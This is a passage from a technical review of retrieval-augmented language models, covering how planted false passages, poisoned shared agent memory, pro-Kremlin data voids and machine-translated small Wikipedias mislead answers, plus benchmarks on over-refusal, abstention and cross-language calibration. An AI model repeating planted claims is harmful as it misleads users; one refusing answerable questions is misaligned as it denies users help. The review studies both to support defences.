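| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

The older events happened before the models' training cutoffs and the newer ones after. Without a passage, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of the newer questions, so they had almost no information to check a false passage against. People also need search most for recent events.

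The Verify instruction, which asked for a check, made the results for older events worse, probably because it also told the model to treat the passage as its source. With o4-mini, 976 answers changed to the false claim and six changed away from it. Lai and Huang separated the two parts of the instruction on 902 of the newer questions. Telling the model to treat the passage as its source raised the share of false answers, and adding the check lowered it again in all five models.

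Verify also made models reject good evidence. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about older events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained more often. For Claude 3.7, 247 answers about newer events no longer repeated the false claim, but 243 of these were abstentions and only four were correct.

A third version of the instructions warned that passages might mislead and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers about older events that were lost under Verify, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point. This version suits questions about settled history, but it could cause errors on questions about office-holders, because the model might keep naming the previous minister. A system that already routes questions by type could use different instructions for each type.

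The false passages were fluent, and no other passage contradicted them, so these rates are close to a worst case. The test was in English and included no regional model. Small regional models would probably do worse on older events, because they can answer fewer of those questions without the passages. When DeepSeek-V3 couldn't answer an older question without the passages, it repeated the false claim 91.6% of the time, even with the basic instructions.

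The way a false claim is presented also affects whether a model follows it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed the same false claim more often when its source seemed credible, and that results from a lookup tool were particularly influential. Developers whose systems deliver search results through tool calling, as Fanar 2.0 does for some services, should test false passages in that form. Good writing also makes false claims more persuasive. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a single polished piece of fabricated evidence shifted even GPT-5 considerably towards a false claim.

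### The same test in ten languages

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, ran a similar test in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Icelandic. They translated 898 English questions about people, places and works, along with true and false passages for each, and gave them to six general models. They measured two rates:

stubborn rate = P(right with a false passage | right with no passage)

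persuasion rate = P(right with a true passage | wrong with no passage)

A good system needs both to be high. The table averages the six models.

| Language | Right with no passage | Stubborn rate | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 46.8% | 13.7% | 81.3% |
| Swahili | 31.0% | 11.1% | 77.7% |
| Icelandic | 30.7% | 14.3% | 79.3% |
| Chinese | 28.2% | 16.4% | 83.0% |
| Bengali | 21.1% | 12.4% | 78.5% |

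Models easily gave up correct answers in every language when given a false passage. The stubborn rate, the share of correct answers they kept, differs little between languages, but the share of questions they could answer correctly without a passage differs much more. Multiplying the first two columns shows that, out of 100 questions with a false passage, the models would have a correct answer and keep it on about six in English and fewer than three in Bengali.

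The stubborn rates are low partly because the instructions told the models to answer from the passage. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini repeated fewer than half of the false claims about older events under the basic instructions in *FutureBench*. Zhao and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning. Translated questions leave out many people and places that matter locally.

On 1,000 yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the average stubborn rate was 28.4%, about twice as high. A false passage about a name or a date is therefore more dangerous than one about a conclusion the model can reach by reasoning.

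The most worrying result for regional systems comes from a test that gave models two passages, a true one in one language and a false one in another. When the question was in the same language as the true passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 65% to 80% of the time, depending on what it already knew. When the question matched the language of the false passage, it was right only 17% to 38% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was right 61% to 77% of the time in the first case and 27% to 51% in the second. The paper describes the columns of these results in two different ways, but the gap appears in every column.

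An Arabic speaker whose search finds a false Arabic page and a true English one may therefore get the false answer. Searching in both languages still helps, because the system may at least detect the disagreement.

### How many pages a false claim has to beat

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared models' answers when a false note was stored alone and when it was stored with a true one. AI agents saved notes to a shared memory, and a model with no other source answered questions from it. When the memory held one false note and no true one, models repeated the false value in 97% to 99% of cases. When it also held a true note, they gave only the false value in 24 of 160 cases (15%) and both values in 46 (29%).

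Models differed most when they had both a true and a false note. Qwen stated the false value in 60% of cases, Gemma in 43% and Llama in 33%, including answers that gave both values. Developers of regional models often build on these three families. When there were three or more false notes and only one true note, the share of answers giving only the false value rose to 42%.

The result suggests that a second page on a subject is very valuable, and many subjects in smaller languages have only one page. But the study tested notes in a shared memory, not web pages, and it measured the benefit of a true note only when the note was later confirmed.

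Systems that read many pages can also be misled. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that search repeatedly and write a long report. Without misleading documents, they never reached the false conclusion that the researchers had chosen. They reached it 54.7% of the time with one misleading document and 58.3% with five. One document was almost as effective as five, so a false claim can get into an answer without many pages supporting it.

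### Ordinary search results

All these experiments used false material made for the purpose. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, instead gave models whatever a search returned. They used 1,891 English samples, two retrievers and six passage counts, from 5 to 100. They also tested three passage orders: the retriever's ranking, its reverse, and a reranker's ranking. The 11 models included Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are close in size to many regional models.

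They calculated three scores:

- The no-degradation rate is how often an answer is at least as good with search as without it.
- Size robustness is how often an answer with more passages is at least as good as the answers with every smaller number.
- Order robustness is 1 − 2σ, averaged over all questions and amounts of text, where σ is the standard deviation of the answer's score across the three orders.

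Every model scored above 75% on all three, which is much better than the experiments with false passages would suggest but still leaves room for many errors. A no-degradation rate of 75% would mean that search made a quarter of the answers worse. For order, an answer that is right in two orders and wrong in the third has a σ of 0.47 and scores only 0.06. A model could score 75% if whether it was right depended on the order for about a quarter of the questions.

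Long answers were less robust than short ones. As passages were added, small models would also have gained more from always keeping their best answer so far. Qwen3 4B would have scored about 15 points higher this way, and GPT-5 about eight.

These results depend on the collection being searched. For two of the five sets of questions, Cao and colleagues searched English Wikipedia, where editors remove many false claims. They also describe an earlier test, RAGuard, which used real misinformation from Reddit. Every system in that test did worse with search than without it. A regional system should therefore come closer to Cao's results if it searches a well-edited collection, but may come closer to RAGuard's if it searches poorly edited pages in a small language.

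### Local Wikipedias

Wikipedia is the obvious collection to retrieve from for a language with few other websites, but its smaller editions have the same shortage of sources. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) notes that editors of African-language editions struggle partly because they lack suitable sources in their own languages. They often have to work from English or French, and readers who know only the local language can't check the result.

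Machine translation fills some of the gap. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 889 articles in many Wikipedia editions. The researchers flagged an article if its creator used Wikipedia's translation tool or had a username ending in "bot", or if most of its recent editors had such usernames.

| Edition | Articles flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Swahili | 41.5% |
| Hindi | 15% |
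| Vietnamese | 13% |
| Most European editions | 7% or less |

A flag doesn't mean an article is wrong, since a careful editor may have corrected the translation. The method misses text that someone translated elsewhere and pasted in, so the true share of machine-made text could be higher. The audit covered only selected subjects. The figures are better for comparing editions than for estimating how much of one edition is machine-made.

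A second source is also less useful as confirmation if it is a translation of the first. If a system finds the same date in an English article and its Swahili translation, it still has only one source for that date.

Greenlandic Wikipedia shows how unreliable a small-language edition can become. Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut, is an official language of Greenland with about 60,000 speakers. On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced that the edition would close. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs had produced some of the text, and later tools such as Google Translate had added more. This machine-translated text was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

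Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had filled much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translations containing grammatical errors and meaningless words. Its one active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to find and delete this material. English Wikipedia has restricted text from language models since March 2026, but enforcing such a rule requires enough fluent editors.

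It was also hard to measure how bad the translation programs were, because Greenlandic had long lacked standard test data (Kristensen-McLachlan and Nedergård, 2024, *A New Benchmark for Kalaallisut-Danish Neural Machine Translation*).

Closing the edition doesn't remove its text from existing indexes. The committee moved what remained to the Wikimedia Incubator, a site for trial projects, and a team that built its collection from an older copy of Wikipedia may still have the articles. A retriever can easily select a nonsensical page about a town because the page still contains the town's name. A language model trained on little real Greenlandic may also fail to detect that the text is nonsense. Developers should have a fluent speaker read a random sample of pages before they index any small edition.

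The Greenlandic errors were at least obvious to anyone who spoke the language. As translation programs improve, they produce fluent sentences with an occasional wrong name, number or negation. These errors are much harder for readers and volunteers to spot.

### Russian state media and data voids

A data void is a subject with no good pages about it, and anyone who wants to spread a false claim can fill it. GDI questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream media barely cover, and analysed 128 answers from each about false or contested claims.

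| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Flagged or contradicted it, as a share of answers that repeated it | 60% | 20% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of answers that repeated it | 28% | 48% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of all 128 answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The bottom row, calculated from the others, is the best measure of how often a reader would be misled. The 70% figure includes answers that warned the reader, such as Claude's about Volnoye. The questions came from subjects chosen because they lacked good coverage, so none of these figures applies to ordinary news questions.

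Mistral's answers also varied when the researchers asked about Volnoye eight times. Some presented the Russian claim as fact, others attributed it, with or without a warning, and at least one reported finding no evidence for it.

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat such claims. Much of the argument concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some argue that its operators publish so much in order to influence chatbots, others that chatbots use these pages mainly where nothing better exists. Both explanations can be true, since when someone invents a battle and publishes pages about it, there are no reliable reports of that battle for a chatbot to use instead.

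GDI's results fit the second explanation but can't establish it, because the brief gives figures only for data voids, not for well-covered subjects. A better test would include questions about both kinds of subject, with and without the suspect sites in the search results. If good coverage mattered most, false answers would largely disappear on well-covered subjects even with those sites included. A regional team would need to run this test in its own language, because a subject covered widely in English may have no coverage in Georgian or Kazakh.

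Other reports from 2026 concern outlets under European Union sanctions. In July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots citing one such outlet. In September, Poukhli's *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) described a test in which Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. Three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. The Insider published a report headlined *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

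The testers asked for these outlets by name, so the result shows that chatbots can give people in the EU a way around the restrictions. The test didn't measure how often the outlets appear in answers to people who didn't ask for them, which is the greater risk for a regional assistant.

### What the defences cost

Developers can block known bad sites or search only approved ones. GDI tested blocking 191 sites with Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for one of 34 answers when they were blocked, down from 30 when they were not. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, and the sample was too small to show an effect either way. Blocking a site doesn't remove its claims from other pages that repeat them. GDI also compiles such lists, so it has an interest in their use.

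Searching only approved sites, as Fanar's Recency service did, gives stronger protection but reduces coverage more. Official status isn't enough to make a source reliable. Government pages are the right source for the rules on a funeral allowance, but the claim about Volnoye also came from a government ministry.

Requiring two independent sources would have prevented a plain "yes" about Volnoye, provided the system recognised that TASS and Sputnik were both quoting the ministry. If two sources are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time, but if one copies the other, the figure stays at 5%.

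This rule costs more in small languages. Suppose that two independent outlets each cover a given fact with probability c. Then

chance that at least one covers it = 1 − (1 − c)²

chance that both cover it = c²

| Chance that each outlet covers the fact | Answerable with one source | Answerable with two | Answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99% | 81% | 18 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

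The figures are invented, but they show why a rule that suits English news could leave a Swahili assistant unable to answer most questions. A team could require two sources only for claims that would do serious harm if false, such as criminal accusations, and let the system accept independent sources in other languages.

Checks on dates and identities take less work. Before the model uses a page about a person or company, a program can compare details such as the country, birth date or registration number with those in the user's question. If a detail conflicts, the system should reject the page. Rejecting pages because a detail is missing would greatly reduce coverage, since many local pages give only a name. In those cases, the system can ask the user which person or company they mean, or state in the answer which one the page describes.

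When sources disagree, the system can also show the disagreement. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares every pair of retrieved passages and classifies each pair as having no conflict or a conflict of fact, time or opinion. Five passages make 10 pairs, and 20 passages make 190. To save time, a small classifier checks each pair first, and the system uses a language model only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. The final answer includes notes on any conflicts.

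This approach keeps more answers than the two-source rule, but it makes them longer and can make a fringe claim look as credible as a well-established fact. It also doesn't help when all the passages share the same error. When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, *ConflictRAG* follows the passage. This gives the right answer if the passage names a minister appointed since the training, but a wrong one if the passage comes from a planted false story.

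Naming the source in the sentence is the easiest safeguard. A system that finds only one source can still answer, as long as it names who made the claim and notes that it found no independent confirmation. Developers shouldn't put this information in a footnote, since many readers won't open it.

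## When the passage that answers the question is missing

Accurate passages don't help if none of them answers the question. The system should then search again or decline to answer, but first it has to detect that the answer is missing. Suppose someone asks PLLuM's assistant for public administration whether a neighbour who paid for a funeral can claim the funeral allowance. The search could fail in three ways, illustrated here with invented details.

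| Case | What happened | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No document exists | None of the 1,943 documents covers neighbours | Adding a document, or telling the user whom to ask |
| The search missed the document | A page has the rule but speaks of "persons outside the family", so it ranks twelfth and the model gets only the top five | Better search |
| The passage doesn't settle the question | The best page lists relatives and adds that others "may qualify in some cases" | A partial answer that names the open point |

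The user can't tell these cases apart, because each one produces either a refusal or a guess. They are also hard to distinguish from the model's input, which always contains passages about the funeral allowance. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't have a page. A search by meaning always returns the closest passages, even if the answer isn't in the index.

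### Finding the cause

Developers can tell the cases apart by having a native speaker search the collection by hand for answers to a sample of failed questions, trying exact names, synonyms and other languages. If the speaker finds nothing, the collection probably lacks the document, though it may be on the web. If the speaker finds the answer, developers can check the system's log to see whether the model received that passage. If it didn't, the search failed; otherwise, the model did. If even the best page doesn't answer the question, neither the search nor the model is at fault.

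Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, automated part of this work. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and checked whether it contained the answer. Eighteen documents didn't, so they kept those questions to test whether a system declines to answer. For other failures, a program checked whether the answer was in the retrieved text. All three work for CustomGPT.ai. In early runs of the company's product, a third of the failures were refusals even though it had retrieved the answer, so a refusal is weak evidence that a document is missing.

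### Two error rates in 18 languages

*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) turns the search test MIRACL into a test of abstention called NoMIRACL. It covers the same 18 languages, with up to ten Wikipedia passages for each question. Its more than 56,000 questions are split into those with no relevant passage and those with at least one.

One English question asks who won the 2022 Abel Prize, an award for mathematicians. The ten passages cover the prize's history, its nomination rules and some earlier winners, but not the 2022 winner. Most of them would probably pass a similarity threshold because they are clearly about the prize.

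The models had to reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". The researchers calculated two rates:

hallucination rate = "yes" replies / questions with no relevant passage

error rate = "I don't know" replies / questions with a relevant passage

Neither rate is very informative on its own, because a model can get an error rate of zero by always replying "yes" or a hallucination rate of zero by always declining.

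Among the models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, average hallucination rates ranged from 17.4% for Mixtral 8x7B to more than 80% for Llama 2, Orca-2 and Aya-101, with GPT-4 at 35.5%. Llama 2 70B had one of the lowest error rates, under 10%, but only because it hardly ever declined to answer. In English it replied "yes" to 97.6% of the questions that had no relevant passage. GPT-4 had the best balance between hallucination rate and error rate.

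The rates also varied by language within the same model.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, hallucination rate | Llama 3 8B, error rate | Mistral 7B, hallucination rate | Mistral 7B, error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 19.2% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| Arabic | 19.6% | 53.6% | 40.4% | 14.4% |
| Thai | 41.6% | 29.2% | 58.8% | 13.6% |
| Swahili | 4.0% | 80.8% | 14.8% | 57.6% |
| Yoruba | 1.6% | 91.7% | 23.6% | 50.0% |

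Hallucination rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers suggest that searches of small Wikipedias return passages that are more obviously irrelevant. That may be part of the reason, but Llama 3 also declined 91.7% of the Yoruba questions that did have a relevant passage. It seems to have declined almost everything in Yoruba, probably because it failed to understand the text rather than out of caution.

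NoMIRACL tests whether a model can recognise an answer but doesn't test whether it can write one. More recent tests cover fewer languages. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined 14.8% of answerable questions in Japanese and 37.0% in English, so a model can decline too often even in a language with plenty of training data.

### Sufficient context

A relevant passage may still not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore define context as sufficient if the passages contain enough information to support a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage in which Ali takes a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

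The definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, a false passage can count as sufficient.

To test automatic labelling, the researchers labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the labels. A smaller model matched 87.8%, and an entailment model matched 82.6% even though it was shown the reference answer. With only 115 pairs, the margin of error on the best result is about five percentage points.

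The researchers then compared how often models declined with and without retrieved passages.

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Much of this fall is welcome, because the passages answered some of the questions. But models also answered when the context was insufficient, and they were often wrong, though they were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Some of these correct answers came from information learned in training, alone or combined with a partial clue, and others were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. A system that declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of them.

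### Questions with no answer to find

Every question Joren and colleagues used had an answer somewhere. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested questions whose answers were newer than the collection. They gave models a March 2025 copy of the video game Minecraft's wiki, with 700 questions it could answer and 300 about features that only later pages describe. One of the 300 is about how much protection is given by copper horse armour, which is missing from the older copy. The table averages 27 models, 13 of them tested both with and without extended reasoning.

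| Measure | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly declined | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

In *DeclineCraft*, retrieval made models decline more often, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from how often the models declined without passages. In Joren and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without them, so retrieval could only lower its rate. The models in *DeclineCraft* rarely declined without passages, and a retrieved list of every kind of horse armour except copper gave them a reason to doubt. Retrieval therefore doesn't always make models overconfident, but developers can't rely on it to make them cautious.

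Extra searches barely improved accuracy and lowered the rate of correct refusals by ten points. After further searches, for example, GPT-OSS 120B used a passage about one creature to answer a question about another. The first search had already found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so later searches could add little. They might help more with a poorer index. Extra searches also gave the model more passages, so the study can't separate the effect of searching again from the effect of reading more.

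Some models denied that the new item existed. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. The researchers count this as a failure because the model couldn't know what had been added. A government assistant could make the same mistake about a benefit introduced last week, and the user might not apply for it.

Larger models were more accurate, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to correct refusals, so a team shouldn't expect a newer base model to solve the problem. Telling models to decline isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues told 12 models of up to 32B parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer, but the models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions. Qwen3 8B answered 61.3% of them and also refused 11.3% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer.

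### IslamicFaithQA

Most tests of abstention are in English, but *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) introduces one in Arabic and English. The test, IslamicFaithQA, has 3,810 items, each with a single short answer. GPT-4.1 labels each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the share labelled incorrect measures hallucination and the share labelled not attempted measures abstention. Its labels matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 200.

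In plain RAG, the model received the five verses closest to the question, out of the Qur'an's 6,236. In agentic RAG, the model decided what to look up and could search again, open a verse or search within a chapter before answering. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the two languages. The researchers gave the three smaller models extra training on Islamic material before adding retrieval.

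| Model | Original | After extra training | With plain RAG | With agentic RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7% | not trained further | 51.5% | 57.3% |
| ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-centred model | 37.8% | 39.6% | 40.8% | not reported |
| Fanar-1-9B | 35.4% | 38.2% | 41.2% | not reported |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9% | 30.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% |

Without retrieval, the Arabic-centred models did best. Plain RAG raised their scores by only one to three points. Agentic RAG raised Qwen3-4B to about the level of the original Fanar-2-27B, a model nearly seven times its size, but its average response time rose from 0.52 to 3.45 seconds. Fanar-2-27B gained much more in English (from 46.9% to 60.2%) than in Arabic (from 50.4% to 54.4%).

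Plain RAG brought only modest gains, partly because relevant documents were missing. The collection contained only the Qur'an, but many of the questions concern inheritance and religious law, which also depend on Hadith and legal scholarship. Abbas and colleagues also used this test to evaluate Fanar-Sadiq, which searches more kinds of sources.

Bhatia and colleagues report the shares of wrong and unattempted answers only for models without retrieval. They examined 36 questions that agentic RAG got right after plain RAG had declined 24 of them and answered the other 12 wrongly. They don't report how many questions plain RAG declined and agentic RAG then answered wrongly. That number matters because repeated searching made models less willing to decline in *DeclineCraft*.

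### When an answer is worth the risk

Counting only correct answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal. Suppose instead that a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

This is above zero, and therefore better than declining, only when

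p > c / (1 + c)

For c = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the system should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, answering gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, while at 70% it loses 0.2 points.

Applying c = 3 to the Arabic results from IslamicFaithQA changes the picture. These are the models without retrieval.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Score per 100 questions |
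| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.2% | 21.5% | 30.3% | −16.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.0% | 12.5% | 71.5% | −21.5 |
| ALLaM-7B | 42.7% | 52.9% | 4.4% | −116.0 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 34.5% | 54.1% | 11.4% | −127.8 |

ALLaM answers far more questions correctly than Qwen3-14B but scores much worse, because it almost never declines to answer. All four systems score below zero, so a system that declined every question would beat them with a score of zero. Fanar-2-27B was right on 69% of the questions it attempted, and it would score zero at a c of about 2.2.

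Developers have to choose c for their own service. A wrong religious ruling or benefits deadline can do far more harm than a wrong film date. Refusals can also do harm, for instance when a user gives up on a benefit. If a refusal loses d points, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (1 + c), which is 70% for c = 3 and d = 0.2.

Do Rosario and colleagues, who credit this scoring method to Kalai and others, set c at 4, which requires 80% confidence. They tested three commercial RAG products, and each was correct on 97% to 98% of the questions it attempted. On the 18 questions with no answer in the collection, each asked three times, Gemini's product answered 98.1% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and the researchers' own 16.7%. OpenAI's product ranked first on the penalised score, although Gemini's had the highest ordinary accuracy. The penalised score treats any answer to the 18 questions as wrong,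 including 33 correct answers that Gemini's product gave from memory. That is fair for a service that promises to use only official documents, but too strict for one that may also use its general knowledge.

### Confidence in other languages

The rule needs an estimate of p, which developers can take from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens or get by asking the model how confident it is. Either estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama 3 was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages.

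In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that assign a probability to each of several options, such as which tool to use. For each model, they found the probability threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, then used the same threshold in 13 other languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accuracy of accepted answers |
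| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | 93.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 points | −1.8 points | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 points | −2.4 points | 91.8% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |

Confidence fell less than accuracy, so the models became overconfident. In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%. If a system uses the 75% threshold for c = 3 and its confidence in Thai is five points too high, an answer with 77% confidence is right 72% of the time. The system still gives that answer, which loses 0.12 points on average (3 × 0.28 − 0.72).

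A shared threshold can also be too strict. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), gpt-6-luna used the same threshold in every language and automatically handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The threshold that kept errors within 5% was 0.52 in English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across the languages tested. Neither study used RAG, where retrieved passages may affect confidence in other ways, but their results are good reasons to set a separate threshold for each language.

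Doing so takes few labelled questions. Du and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 93.7% with 50 questions per language and 94.7% with 200. The bigger drawback is lower coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Restoring 95% accuracy reduced coverage to 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Coverage was lower in Tamil because confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, a problem that adjusting the scale can't fix.

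People from the region should write or translate the calibration questions. Du and colleagues found that models scored higher in every comparison when a language model, rather than a human, had translated the test items. On a Tamil reading test, the gap between Tamil and English scores was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with machine translations. A threshold set on machine-translated questions would therefore probably be too low for real users.

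### Ways to make a system decline

Each method reduces some wrong answers, but most also give up some right ones.

| Method | What it does well | Coverage it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity threshold | Removes unrelated passages at almost no cost | Questions worded differently from the right passage |
| Sufficiency check | Catches passages on the subject that lack the answer | Correct answers that draw on partial evidence and the model's own knowledge |
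| Second search in another language | May find the answer | None directly, but it can turn correct refusals into wrong answers |
| Training the model to decline | Can raise correct refusals sharply | Often a large share of answerable questions |

Chen and colleagues built a sufficiency check that takes only 36.5 milliseconds. It combines three small programs that check whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer and whether the passages are sufficient when read together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, it scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a method that measures relevance. But ranking two versions is easier than deciding whether the passages for a single question are sufficient, which again requires a threshold. The test sets were in English.

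To lose fewer correct answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, so that a confident model could still answer from partial evidence. On one test, when Gemini answered about 70% of the questions, this made its answers over five points more accurate than using confidence alone. Strict rules lose more correct answers. *MTRACE* (2025), which describes a system for searching multilingual archives, reports that the system declined all 10 unanswerable questions but also 18 of the 40 answerable ones.

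Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make it decline answerable ones. In *DeclineCraft*, a 3B model trained this way refused 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Training can also increase hallucinations in one language and reduce them in another. When Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on NoMIRACL's practice questions, its hallucination rate rose from 19.6% to 83.0% in Arabic but fell from 20.0% to 12.5% in Bengali. Even ordinary adaptation to a language may change how often a model declines. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, adapted models that had been warned about unsolvable problems declined more of them in the target language, but also declined more of the solvable ones.

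A second search in another language is the only method in the table that can supply the missing evidence. Park and colleagues found that searching Wikipedia in several languages raised one model's score on Arabic questions from 38.42 without retrieval to 43.60, even though Arabic Wikipedia almost never had the page marked as containing the answer. They didn't test multilingual search as a second step after a failed search in Arabic.

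The extra passages can also confuse a model. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), placing an unrelated English paragraph before a question made Llama 3.1 8B decline to answer 80.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 3B 99.8%. The models apparently looked for the answer only in that paragraph, as if taking a reading test. A system should therefore run the second search only when a check finds the first passages insufficient, and check the new passages before giving them to the model. If those are also insufficient, it can tell the user what it found and what remains unanswered, for example that the government's page covers relatives but gives no rule for neighbours.

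## When the right answer depends on culture, religion or country

Some questions have no single right answer, so an accurate retrieved passage can fully support an answer that is right for one user and wrong for another. Schools of Islamic law disagree about how to divide certain estates, and six governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Customs also differ between countries that share a language, so advice on table manners that suits Spain may not suit Mexico.

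When a system quotes scripture, only one wording is acceptable. A paraphrase that would be fine in a news summary is an error if the system presents it as a verse of the Qur'an.

Fanar-Sadiq, the Islamic service in Fanar 2.0, has separate methods for several of these cases. Abbas and colleagues argue that a system that handles every question by searching for text and then writing an answer will misquote verses, give rulings without proper sources and make mistakes in arithmetic. Fanar-Sadiq therefore sorts questions into nine types.

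| Question type | How the system answers |
| --- | --- |
| Religious rulings | Searches legal and religious texts, then writes a ruling with citations |
| Qur'an verses | Looks them up in a database |
| General Islamic knowledge | Searches a document collection |
| Zakat (obligatory alms) | Calculates the amount by fixed rules |
| Inheritance | Calculates the shares by fixed rules |
| Supplications | Copies a stored prayer with its source |
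| Islamic calendar | Converts dates by fixed rules |
| Prayer times and the direction of Mecca | Calculates them from the user's location |
| Greetings | Writes a short reply |

Even the calculated answers can vary by place. The dawn prayer begins when the sun is a certain angle below the horizon, but the four methods the system supports use angles from 15° to 19.5°. At the equator around an equinox, this puts the earliest and latest times 18 minutes apart, and the gap is larger farther north or south. Islamic dates can differ by a day because some countries rely on local sightings of the new moon, and the system warns users about this. If it can't identify the user's city, it gives prayer times for Doha, with a disclaimer.

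### Rulings and verses

For a question such as whether Islam permits music, the system retrieves up to 12 documents. The model is instructed to separate the ruling from the evidence and to state which situations the ruling covers. It is also instructed to rank the Qur'an first, followed by authenticated Hadith, scholarly consensus and reasoning by analogy, and to acknowledge uncertainty when sources conflict. Whether a user learns of a disagreement therefore depends on which views the search finds and how well the model follows its instructions.

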